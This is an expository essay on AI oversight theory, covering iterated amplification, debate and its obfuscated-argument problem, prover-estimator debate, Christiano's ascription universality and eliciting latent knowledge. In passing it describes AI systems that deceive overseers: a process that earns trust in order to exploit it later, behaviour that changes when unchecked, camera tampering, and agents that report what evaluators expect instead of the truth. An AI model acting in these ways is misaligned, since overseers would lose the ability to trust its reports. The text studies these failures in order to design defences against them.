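With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits.

Now suppose that answering Q involves the subquestion Q′. The same subquestion may come up in answering many other questions. "When did the war end?" could help someone who wants to know what caused a famine, and also someone who wants to know how old a veteran is. Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that lead to Q′, including Q itself, and let each have N subquestions. One way to produce Q′ is to use the special method (probability ½), pick one of these questions, and then pick Q′ from its N subquestions. Therefore

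µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The subquestion is simpler than Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The bound guarantees this when Q accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. If N is 16, this limit is 1/32, so a person who sees only the subquestion must have at most a 1-in-32 chance of guessing that it came from Q. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original question.

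For example, suppose 40 questions, each with a complexity of 30 bits, all lead to the same subquestion. The sum of their probabilities divided by 32 is 1.25 times the probability of any one of them, so the subquestion has a complexity below 29.7 bits. If only eight questions lead to it, the bound is 32 bits, which doesn't guarantee progress.

Christiano also estimates what complexity would be safe. One person inventing a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce roughly 200,000 in a year. He thinks ten people making some deliberate effort to find attacks could feasibly test whether 100 million random questions include an attack. He would feel fairly safe with that many questions (about 27 bits) and unsafe with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but he doesn't know at what point between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

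He is sure that this isn't the right definition. One problem is that it measures how often a question comes up, which has little to do with how hard it is to answer well. "What should I do?" comes up all the time but can be hard to answer. Discarding information can also make a question ambiguous. A worker who has only the question "When did the war end?" can't tell which war the questioner meant, but if someone adds the name of the war, fewer questions lead to the subquestion and its complexity goes up. The method therefore tries to remove some of the context that workers need to interpret a question.

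### A core for reasoning

Christiano accepts that a group built this way would lose some abilities. It would translate French sentences without any translator reading a whole sentence, and after enough rounds it might know no French and have to consult a dictionary. The impoverished overseer at the bottom of the tree could answer only the billion or so most common questions. Christiano cares about whether enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily capable by learning from outside sources.

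If they could, the answers to those simple questions would form what he calls a "core" for reasoning. We could in principle record the answers in an enormous lookup table, and the group could reach any level of sophistication by consulting it often enough. Christiano argues that some core must exist if humans are universal at all, since we could include every question that a person can articulate in a lifetime. It is much less clear that a *small* core exists. If amplification works well, he sees about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core that people understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from human behaviour.

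The rule table of a Turing machine is already a tiny core for computing, but Christiano needs a core with further properties. One is that the group must stay corrigible as it grows, meaning that it keeps trying to help the user, stays honest and leaves the user in control. He gives an example of harmless-looking questions that fail to ensure this. One worker asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. The next worker asks what behaviour is best according to those values. The answer may be to stop the user from interfering, since the description is probably slightly wrong and a user who noticed would correct it. Christiano recommends asking instead what to do given that the description is only a best guess. Both versions of the second question are short and clear, and a worker who checked only whether the answer followed from the question would see nothing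 wrong with either.

### What a judge can settle by watching a debate

In the groups described so far, every worker tries to help. Debate does not assume this, and researchers have proved stronger theorems about it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

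H alone can settle the problems in the class P. If an AI can show H one piece of evidence, H can also settle the problems in NP, such as large Sudoku puzzles, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Letting an opponent reply to the evidence takes H one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and each further round adds another level. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

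The proof starts by writing the claim that the answer to question q is yes as a formula:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice argues for yes and chooses the values that follow ∃, while Bob argues for no and chooses those that follow ∀. If the formula is true, Alice can play an x₀ that makes the rest true whatever Bob does. What remains after Bob's move is still true, so she again has a good choice, and at the end H accepts. If the formula is false, Bob has a good reply at every turn and H rejects. Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1. With "∃x ∀y: x or y is 1", Alice wins by playing 1. With "∃x ∀y: x equals y", Bob wins by playing the number Alice didn't.

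A textbook theorem shows that we can write every PSPACE problem in this form, and its main idea is repeated halving. Suppose Alice claims that a program gets from state *a* to state *b* in 2ⁿ steps. Her claim is true if there is a midpoint *m* such that the program gets from *a* to *m* in 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps and from *m* to *b* in another 2ⁿ⁻¹. Alice names *m*, and Bob picks the half he disputes. After *n* rounds, they disagree about a single step. A run of a billion steps takes 30 rounds.

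Irving and colleagues use the same method to count primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the upper half, which has only two. She then claims one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and he disputes the second count. She claims one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16, he disputes the second count again, and she has to say that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check a few additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5.

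Amplification has the same reach in theory, because recursion to a polynomial depth also gives exactly PSPACE.

This result assumes that the judge carries out H perfectly, whereas people tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The halving method works only when each step has a definite result. If a simulation involves chance, Alice could choose a long run of lucky events that are each plausible but together lead to a very improbable outcome. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and say that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question.

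However, the judge doesn't need to understand the whole debate. Suppose two debaters have narrowed a dispute about a several-thousand-page proof to one inference in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. They agree that a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one such forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that there is only one such free functor. She is close to being a human transistor, yet she can correctly check a step she doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, since a statement that looks logical may contain a hidden flaw.

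The judge also doesn't need to read much. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect. The paper's basic protocol applies to any computation that a circuit of simple logic gates can perform. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks that gate against its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, this takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. The paper shows that the same idea covers essentially everything debate can decide efficiently.

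Again, the debaters are all-powerful. Bob wouldn't need that power in the circuit example, because he could recompute every gate and find the error. Finding it would be much harder if the full computation were too long for anyone to write down.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe running into this difficulty when they tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or by changing what an ambiguous word meant halfway through. The researchers found rules that dealt with these tricks. For ambiguity, they let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent, who doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under dispute. But they found no rule that dealt with arguments containing a fatal error neither side can locate.

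Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A mathematician can quickly show that it is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none from X upwards. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which. If she could always tell, she could use the answers to narrow the search until she found a factor, and factoring a number that large is extremely hard.

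Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest proof. The physics arguments worried them more. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong, then argues for it and repeats the procedure. After many rounds, either he is defending something true or he has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

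Checking individual steps doesn't help a judge much when neither debater knows where the error is. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, she has a 2% chance of finding the error. If she began by thinking the argument was as likely to be sound as to contain one error, finding 20 correct steps should raise her confidence that it is sound from 50% to only 50.5%. She would need to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of catching the error.

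If the argument could fail only when at least 100 of its steps were wrong, 20 checks would have about an 88% chance of exposing a bad argument. The problem is therefore long arguments that one mistake can ruin, rather than length alone. Honest arguments are often like this too. A dishonest debater can claim that a sound proof has a flaw somewhere, and the judge sees the same thing whether or not the claim is true.

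Barnes and Christiano also connect this failure of checkability with access. An expert may reach a conclusion quickly using concepts she trusts from long experience. To convince a layperson, she has to build a different, much longer argument from simpler steps, and her expertise may not help her find errors in that argument. Having seen hundreds of similar problems, she may sense that her opponent's reasoning is suspicious, but she can't pass this experience on in a debate.

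Barnes and Christiano conclude that the original hope was too optimistic. If the debaters have only polynomial time, we can trust roughly the conclusions in a class called MA, where a debater can write out a complete argument that a judge, who may flip coins, can check. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE. They expect the same limit to affect iterated amplification, since a question may break down into subquestions that the agent can't answer.

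### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater does only polynomial work and still wins against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge's work is also efficient.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. This is a fair description of judgements such as whether a contract clause is reasonable. It also makes the theory harder, because some of the best-known theorems about checking a single powerful prover are false when the computation depends on a black box. They get around this by making two provers compete in a debate. In one result, for a computation that takes T steps and S units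 of memory, the provers need time proportional to T log T, the judge needs time proportional to S log T, and people answer a constant number of questions. A human rater would see only a fixed number of sentences from a contract, however long it is.

This is a strong result about efficiency, but it assumes that the debaters can write out their reasoning in natural language so that careful people, given enough time, could judge it correct. That is much of what amplification needs from language, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state it as a key limitation. The theorem doesn't cover an AI that relies on a pattern it can't write out in this way.

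A polynomial number of steps can also be very large. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes the version of a computation that an AI can judge from the longer version that a human can. If the AI's version has a million steps and the human's has the cube of that, 10¹⁸, a system that writes a billion steps a second would need more than 30 years to write out the human's version. The debaters would therefore have to use the short version as a guide and write out only a few parts of the long one, which again makes obfuscated arguments possible.

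Prover-estimator debate, which the same researchers proposed in 2025, is meant to solve this problem. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true without having to say which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99.9%. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the error is can't reliably find an estimate to attack, so hiding the error from herself no longer helps her. An honest estimator can succeed with computing power comparable to the prover's.

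The main assumption is that the prover has a stable argument for a true claim, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps isn't stable, because if each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 37% chance. The protocol therefore protects against fragile dishonest arguments but also excludes fragile honest ones. Long mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense unless someone can check them mechanically. A historian's argument that draws on many independent sources may be more stable. Nobody has shown how many of the questions that matter for oversight have stable arguments, or that training would find the estimator's strategy.

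Researchers have since returned to protocols with a single prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends doubly-efficient proofs of this kind to computations that consult an oracle, which could make an opponent unnecessary in some cases. But the protocol still depends on human judgement. When the oracle stands for a person's verdict on one step, the theory assumes that the verdict is correct, or at least correct on average. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, perhaps because the short text leaves out something they would have noticed in context, the protocol can work exactly as proved and still give the wrong answer.

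## Christiano's definition of a universal overseer

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposes a condition called ascription universality. It is his attempt to define what it would take for an overseer to know everything that a machine's calculations imply. Suppose a machine proposes to rewire a power station, and its calculations imply that the new wiring will overheat in July. The overseer needs to know this, whether or not anyone thought to ask. Following the machine's calculations step by step isn't enough, because people who run a chess program by hand from a table of rules can report its move without seeing what the move implies about the position. Christiano admits that the name is awkward, and he chose it partly to save better names for the better definitions he hoped would follow.

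### Finding out what a computation believes

Christiano starts with the overseer, A, which answers questions in a fixed language, L. We find out what A believes by asking it. If we ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and A answers "probably", we credit A with that belief. This method would misjudge some people, since a Spanish speaker has beliefs that an English questionnaire would miss, and a liar's answers differ from his beliefs. But people use an overseer for its answers, so we don't count beliefs that it can't or won't report.

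The computation being overseen, C, may be a program that nobody designed to answer questions, so Christiano allows many more ways of ascribing beliefs to it.

- We can feed it questions in some code and treat its outputs as answers.
- We can treat it as pursuing a goal and ask which beliefs would make its behaviour sensible. If a chess program gives up a pawn to gain one move, and we assume it is trying to win, we can infer that it values the move more than the pawn.
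- We can ask how its output depends on the facts. Suppose C outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number had been composite. Then in some sense C knows that 113,327 is prime. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this precise, since 113,327 could not have been composite.
- We can apply any of these methods to a single part of C, or to how C behaves under particular conditions.

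Different methods of ascribing beliefs can give different results. For example, we ascribe beliefs about chess to a chess program if we treat it as trying to win, but beliefs about people if we treat it as trying to pass for a human player. Christiano requires the overseer to be better informed than C under every *reasonable* method of ascription.

Christiano doesn't define "reasonable" and calls this the biggest source of informality in his account. His guiding idea is that someone who ascribes knowledge to a program mustn't be the one supplying it. For example, a program that outputs "yes" to every question will output "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. That answer is correct, but anyone who credits the program with knowing it is relying on their own knowledge of the theorem.

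### When one set of beliefs dominates another

No overseer could meet a definition of "better informed" that required more accurate estimates of every quantity, because learning a true fact can make some beliefs less accurate. For example, a detective who learns that an innocent man was near the scene of a crime is better informed than before, but her estimate of his guilt is now less accurate.

Christiano therefore compares the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of a third party, the evaluator. The definition uses these symbols:

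- X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits. It could be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't.
- 𝔼¹[X] is the overseer's estimate of X.
- 𝔼²[X] is the estimate that we ascribe to the computation.
- 𝔼[X] is the evaluator's own estimate.
- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is some fact about the overseer's and the computation's beliefs, and the bar "|" means "given".

From the evaluator's viewpoint, the overseer's beliefs *dominate* the computation's if, for every X and every suitable Φ,

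𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The left side is the evaluator's estimate of X after she learns Φ. The right side is what she then expects the overseer's estimate to be. The two are equal if she adopts the overseer's estimate whatever she learns about what the overseer and the computation believe.

Suppose she learns that the overseer gives rain a probability of about 0.7 and the computation gives it about 0.2. The right side is 0.7, so dominance requires her to put the chance of rain at 0.7 too. If she would put it at 0.6 instead, she must think the computation reflects something the overseer missed, and dominance fails.

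This is stricter than requiring the overseer to be right on average. For example, suppose the overseer gives a 0.7 probability of rain on each of 100 days, and the evaluator expects rain on 70 of them. On 50 of these days the computation gives 0.9, and she expects rain on 45. On the other 50 it gives 0.2, and she expects rain on 25. The overseer's estimate is right on average, but she would change it to 0.9 or 0.5 once she saw the computation's estimate. A dominating overseer would already have used whatever information the computation was using.

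Christiano restricts Φ to "nice" facts, which are simple to define and, roughly, concern only finitely many estimates, each within some margin. The restriction deals with a relative of the liar paradox. Let X be 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. An estimate clearly below one half is badly wrong because X is then 1, and an estimate clearly above it is wrong because X is then 0. The overseer can avoid both errors only by giving an estimate very close to one half, and even this works only if the evaluator can't learn exactly which side of one half the estimate is on. Christiano isn't certain this is the right condition, but he thinks it is at least roughly what we want.

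Dominance also depends on how a program produces its estimates. Two programs could give identical estimates, one by calculating them carefully and the other because a programmer guessed the numbers and typed them in. An evaluator might reasonably trust only the calculated estimates.

### An overseer that grows with the computation

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because someone could always build a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of overseers, written A[C], with one overseer for each computation C. The family is ascription universal, relative to the evaluator 𝔼 and the language L, if for every C, A[C] dominates C under every reasonable ascription.

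Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine with a modest slowdown. When a commenter asked what this meant, he gave a target for an idealised form of HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. A tree with a budget of *kn* should dominate any tree with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k* greater than 1. If *k* were 3, overseeing a tree with a budget of a million would take a budget of three million. The definition includes the efficiency claim because an overseer that needed a trillion times as much work would be useless.

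In the ideal version, the overseer depends only on how complex C is. For example, a debate with *n* rounds might dominate any fast computation with *n* − 1 rounds of alternation between "there is" and "for every". In the practical version, the overseer can also use C itself as a hint. If C trains a neural network, the debaters might share the network's internal numbers throughout training.

### What the definition asks of language

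The language L restricts only the overseer, A. We may infer C's beliefs from its moves or its memory, but A gets credit only for what it can say in L. If L can't state a belief, any consequences of it that L can state still count.

Suppose L has no word for oxygen. The overseer could still say that a candle in a sealed jar will go out, that a mouse in the jar will die, and that both will happen sooner if the jar is small. With enough answers like these, we could credit the overseer with knowing much of what a chemist knows about the jar. The definition therefore requires less than expressibility, the claim that every needed thought or step has a sentence of its own. Most of the consequences that people fear from AI can also be stated in ordinary English.

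The definition also comes close to requiring access to C's reasoning. But an overseer that reached all of C's conclusions independently would qualify, even if it couldn't retrace that reasoning. However, X can be a fact about C, such as whether C will behave differently once nobody is checking. If C has accurate beliefs about its own plans, a universal overseer must know at least as much about those plans.

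### Deduction and physical models

Christiano tries the idea on four kinds of computation. In three of them, C searches through programs until it finds one, *f*, that correctly answers a set of past questions, and then uses *f* to answer new ones. This is roughly what machine learning does. The overseer, which Christiano takes to be HCH, can see the past questions and answers.

The easiest case is deduction, where *f* starts from facts and a few axioms, such as the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", and draws a short series of conclusions. HCH can follow every step and work out how likely the past answers would be if the axioms were true. Suppose HCH starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the axioms are worthless and *f* is only guessing. If *f* then gets 20 yes-or-no questions right, which guessing would achieve about once in a million attempts, the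 odds become roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour of the axioms. HCH can then accept the axioms and draw all the conclusions that *f* draws.

In physical modelling, *f* sets up a simulated situation, runs it forward and reads off the answer. The same argument from past success can justify trust in the physics. But suppose *f* simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. A generous way of ascribing beliefs would credit C with beliefs about them, such as that Alice is about to leave. The overseer has only the positions of the atoms, and it could state them all in English without knowing that Alice is about to leave.

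The overseer needs what Christiano calls a "bridging" hypothesis, which links the low-level description to the terms people use. For example, the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. The overseer could search for such links and keep those that explain things it already knows about the room. Christiano hopes this search won't be much harder than finding the physics was, because physics that explains many high-level facts must already encode part of the link. That seems plausible for temperature, where the link fits in a sentence, but nobody has written down a comparable link between atoms and someone's intention to leave a room.

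### A method that nobody would think of

Christiano's third case is an invented form of reasoning that works but that no person would naturally use. The program *f* has to forecast one event, such as whether the stock market will go up today. It fills in a square table of numbers (a matrix) whose rows and columns stand for statements about the world. Each entry represents the probability that its row's statement and its column's statement are both true, so the entry where a statement meets itself represents the probability of that statement alone.

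If one statement is certainly true, its entry in the table with any other statement must equal the other statement's probability. If two statements together imply a third, their joint entry can't exceed the entry for one of them with the third. As a matrix, the table must also be positive semidefinite, because the average of a squared quantity can't be negative. Among all the tables that satisfy these constraints, *f* picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries. It then returns the entry for the event it has to forecast.

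A small table shows how this works. Suppose a cut in interest rates guarantees that the market rises. Let *p* be the probability of a rise and *q* the probability of a cut. The probability of both is then *q*.

| | Known fact | Market rises | Rates are cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known fact** | 1 | *p* | *q* |
| **Market rises** | *p* | *p* | *q* |
| **Rates are cut** | *q* | *q* | *q* |

The determinant is *q*(*p* − *q*)(1 − *p*). The three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is ⅓. Then *q* = ⅓ and *p* = ⅔, so *f* gives a 67% chance of a rise. This answer is sensible because the method assigns equal probability to the three possibilities (a cut with a rise, a rise without a cut, and neither).

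Now suppose the table has a thousand unlabeled rows. Row 417 stands for the statement that a large bank is about to fail, and its entry is 0.9. The overseer can easily learn from experience that *f* makes good forecasts about the market, but it doesn't dominate C unless it also knows about the bank. L already contains the sentence "entry 417 is 0.9", but nobody could learn from that sentence alone that the bank is about to fail.

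Christiano doesn't think the overseer can rely on the argument for why this kind of table tends to contain accurate beliefs. Finding that argument is an extra problem that may be much harder than finding *f*, and a version that people could understand might be much longer than *f*. He also doubts that every good method of reasoning has a clean argument in its favour. The overseer therefore has to use the method's success to infer what the rows mean and whether to believe them.

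Christiano suggests searching for a matching between rows and statements, then comparing two explanations. One is that the procedure happens to produce good forecasts under this matching. The other is that the world tends to be as the table with the largest determinant describes it. The second also explains why the table agrees with facts the overseer already knew. If explaining both the forecasts and this agreement makes it simpler overall, the overseer should give it a higher probability and believe the table's other entries too, including the one about the bank.

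Christiano says this is speculative and that he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies to such a case. The argument also depends on the simplest matching being the true one. With a thousand unlabelled rows, a wrong matching might fit the known facts equally well.

### A reasoner that designs another reasoner

In the fourth case, C contains a process *f* that designs a new method of reasoning, *g*. We might trust *g* with little testing if there were good reasons for its design, as people do with code they have written. For example, if someone writes a program that searches for proofs and accepts only those that pass a proof checker, they trust its theorems mainly because of its design.

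The overseer can't use past performance to tell whether *g* works, because *g* has no track record. But if the overseer already dominates *f*, and *f* contains good reasons to expect *g* to work, the overseer knows those reasons. It can then approach *g* as a new case, starting with all the knowledge in *f*.

Christiano is tentatively optimistic about overseeing a designer that has reasons for trusting its design, and much more worried about opaque methods that "just work". In the first case, the overseer can try to learn the designer's reasons. But if a search kept a method because it scored well, there may be no such reasons, which would leave the overseer with only the score and the numbers inside the method.

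### Trust from a track record

Christiano lets a universal reasoner rely on an intuition simply because it works, without having to explain it. One of his examples is Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who stated many theorems without proving them. If other people later prove most of the theorems, an overseer can argue that Ramanujan's intuitions are usually right and that the next one probably is too. A worker in an amplification tree could be given the subquestion "Has he been right before?" The overseer can make this argument in natural language even if Ramanujan can't put his intuition into words.

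The overseer has to do more when the same intuitions suggest facts that nobody can check. Suppose one hypothesis is that a process is always right, and another is that it is right only in cases people can check. Both predict that the process will pass every check, so passing doesn't change their relative probability. If the overseer starts out thinking the first is 20 times as likely as the second, it will still think so after a thousand successful checks.

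A commenter worried that the less favourable hypothesis could end up with a probability near 50%, far too high for a scheme that relies on such judgements repeatedly. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He added that a process that is right only where someone checks is probably not catastrophic unless it is optimising to push the system off course.

His rule about track records has an exception, because a process might give true answers in order to earn trust that it can exploit later. Its record would then be a consequence of its plan, and the overseer would learn nothing about the plan from more good results. To dominate such a process, the overseer has to know what is going on inside it.

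The overseer needs only the facts that the process knows, which takes less than a full understanding of the process. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. It finds the line far more easily than a person could by hand, but he thinks it probably doesn't know anything that its user doesn't.

### Whose viewpoint counts

Since dominance is relative to an evaluator, an overseer can be universal from one person's viewpoint and not from another's. Christiano says a debate with Alice as judge can't be universal from his viewpoint unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, but a user with different beliefs might disagree.

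He defends this by appealing to the definition's purpose. If C proposes a computer with a hidden backdoor that would really let an attacker in, a universal overseer knows about the backdoor, so an evaluator who accepts that the overseer is universal has no reason to expect the trick to succeed. It might still succeed if C makes an assumption that seems silly to the overseer but turns out to be true. But people worry about AI because of arguments that something bad will happen, and Christiano thinks a technique that answers those arguments has addressed the problem.

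This is reasonable, but evaluators can be wrong. A fraud's follower may adopt his opinion on every subject, and the equation then holds for them as it does for an expert and her student. The condition requires the follower's trust to survive any suitable fact about what the fraud believes, so it excludes a fraud whose private beliefs would expose him, but not one who sincerely believes his own false claims.

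Another commenter asked what happens if X is something only the evaluator knows, such as a random number she has just thought of. No overseer could match her estimate, so none could dominate anything. The commenter proposed a weaker condition, that once the evaluator has heard the overseer's estimate of X, further facts about either set of beliefs shouldn't change her mind.

Christiano replied with a counterexample, which we can illustrate with two boxes. One holds 10 coins and the other 90. The overseer and the computation both know each box's contents, but only the evaluator knows which box someone will open, and she doesn't know its contents. The overseer estimates that the opened box will hold 50 coins, the average of the two. If the evaluator then learns that the overseer believes 90 coins are in the box she knows will be opened, she changes her estimate to 90. The weaker condition therefore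 fails too, even though the computation knows nothing that the overseer doesn't.

The problem gets worse with impoverished overseers, because people who still have the know-how these overseers lose can't regard a group of them as universal. We would have to judge the group from an equally impoverished viewpoint, and a commenter asked why anyone should trust that viewpoint. Christiano compared it to being convinced that someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to do good. The AI might still cause a disaster that any chemist would have foreseen, but Christiano thinks we should be fairly happy with the result.

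The comparison is less reassuring if the missing knowledge is what people use to notice when someone is manipulating them. Christiano said he expected the definition to change before the issue mattered in practice. He would prefer a definition that deals directly with justified belief, but philosophers have long worked on that without making the kind of progress he would need.

### Beliefs that depend on the interpreter

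A commenter raised another difficulty with Christiano's method of ascription, arguing that we can't in general deduce an imperfect reasoner's beliefs from its outputs, even if we prefer simple explanations. If a chess program loses its queen, it may have valued the queen and miscalculated, or it may have placed no value on the queen. On this view, interpreters assign beliefs to the program rather than discover them.

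Christiano doesn't assume there is a fact about what a computation really believes, so he requires the overseer to dominate the computation under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. He also allows silly ascriptions. For example, we could say that an adding machine has beliefs about which operations please God, but this makes it no harder to dominate, because those beliefs contain no information. He says a computation is hard to dominate only when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

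That answer works well for silly ascriptions. It is less helpful with the simulated room, where the atoms do contain information about Alice and someone has to decide how much of the work of extracting it to credit to C. The same difficulty affects language models. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that distinguishing strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's internal beliefs and goals. They think such claims are difficult at best, and that for current models there may be no single correct answer.

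In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger describes a different gap. If a system deceives its programmers, a table listing its answer to every possible input would give the same deceptive answers, but without any thinking to which we could ascribe hidden beliefs. Anyone who looks for beliefs only inside the finished system might therefore call the table safe. Hubinger thinks something similar could happen in practice, since distillation might produce a model that only stores the results of dangerous reasoning done elsewhere.

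Christiano agreed that the table is easy to dominate and said the overseer should instead try to dominate the training process that produced it. This fixes the definition but makes it harder to satisfy, because researchers who could see everything inside a finished model would still have to understand how training put it there.

Hubinger had summarised the idea slightly differently, as a property of a single system whose stated beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs we could ascribe to it. Later in 2019, a reader pointed out in *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* that an automatic streetlight would meet this definition. It is on when it is dark and off when it is light, and there is nothing more to learn from it, but it would be a hopeless overseer. Hubinger's version describes honesty, while Christiano's compares how much two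 systems know. Christiano nevertheless thought that something like Hubinger's version was probably the better approach in the long run, and mentioned that Irving had been calling a similar property "belief closure" at OpenAI.

Ascription universality is best understood as a first attempt to define universality, and finding the right definition is still an open problem. Nobody can prove that HCH or debate is universal until somebody solves it.

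### What might satisfy the definition

Christiano also asks which real procedures could be universal. He describes three practical candidates for overseeing a neural network:

- a debate with a human judge, in which the debaters train jointly with the network and can refer to individual examples from its training data;
- a form of amplification in which the agent trains jointly with the network and the overseer can look up the same examples;
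- HCH with interpretability tools, which extract information about what the network is computing.

He writes that none of these is plausibly universal without an additional mechanism, even if perfect versions of HCH or debate are. He decided to study the perfect versions first to find out what universality requires before dealing with practical difficulties. Even the perfect versions would need limits on what each person reads.

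Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) later took up a closely related problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model has information about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to report that information. Here an overseer needs honest answers from only one model, rather than having to match all the knowledge that any computation could contain.

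Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stated this problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent an agent's environment as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and its beliefs as a causal model of that environment. They avoid the word "reasonable" by assuming that the agent has beliefs of a definite form. In their main example, an AI reads weather reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't directly reward correct answers about it.

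They prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent could instead learn to give whatever answers its evaluators would judge to be true. While the evaluators are always right, it behaves exactly like an honest agent and earns the same rewards. The two agents behave differently only when conditions change, for example if the evaluators later rely on a jammed wind gauge. The honest agent then reports the wind it infers from other measurements, while the other agent reports what the gauge shows.

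The theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so behavioural training might still produce honest agents most of the time. It also doesn't cover methods that involve inspecting the agent's internals, such as Christiano's candidates that use shared weights or interpretability tools. But it does show that honesty and vocabulary are separate problems. Friedl and colleagues assume that every variable in the environment has a name that any question can use, and the agent that tells evaluators what they would believe is still possible.

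## Evidence from psychology and linguistics on knowledge people cannot put into words

A bilingual person can translate a French sentence into good English in a few seconds without being able to say how she chose the words. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave Christiano this example of a task that is hard to split into parts. The translator has learned from many sentences and their translations, and she may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence and waiting for an English one to come to mind. If so, she can't hand parts of the job to helpers or write instructions for them.

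Christiano accepts this but proposes to split the task anyway and let the quality fall, hoping the group can relearn the skill from outside sources. Dai thinks people's sense of how to be corrigible is just as hard to state, so splitting the task would damage that too.

The finished translation is a sentence, so the result can be expressed in language. But access is a problem, because nobody can report the process that produced it. Checking the translation may also be a problem, because a reader of the whole paragraph can hear that a phrase is wrong, but a worker who sees only two words of it can't.

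### Writing out a meaning

Christiano suggests translating in two stages. Some workers turn a French sentence into a description of its meaning, and others turn the description into English. The workers ask whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, how phrases like it occur in a database, and what would follow if a proposed meaning were right.

He illustrates this with the ambiguous phrase "something you design for the present". One worker asks for a plausible meaning and receives nested messages. They amount to the following, with letters in place of his pointers.

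- The expression E refers to a thing, T.
- Anyone who uses E implies that the person they are addressing regularly performs an action, D.
- D is the action of designing T for use at the time when D takes place.

Here "the present" means now. If it meant a gift, the last line would instead be that D is designing T to go with a gift, as someone might design a ribbon. A worker can compare the two descriptions without an intuitive sense of English. The description also makes explicit that "you design" refers to a habit, which most readers would understand without noticing.

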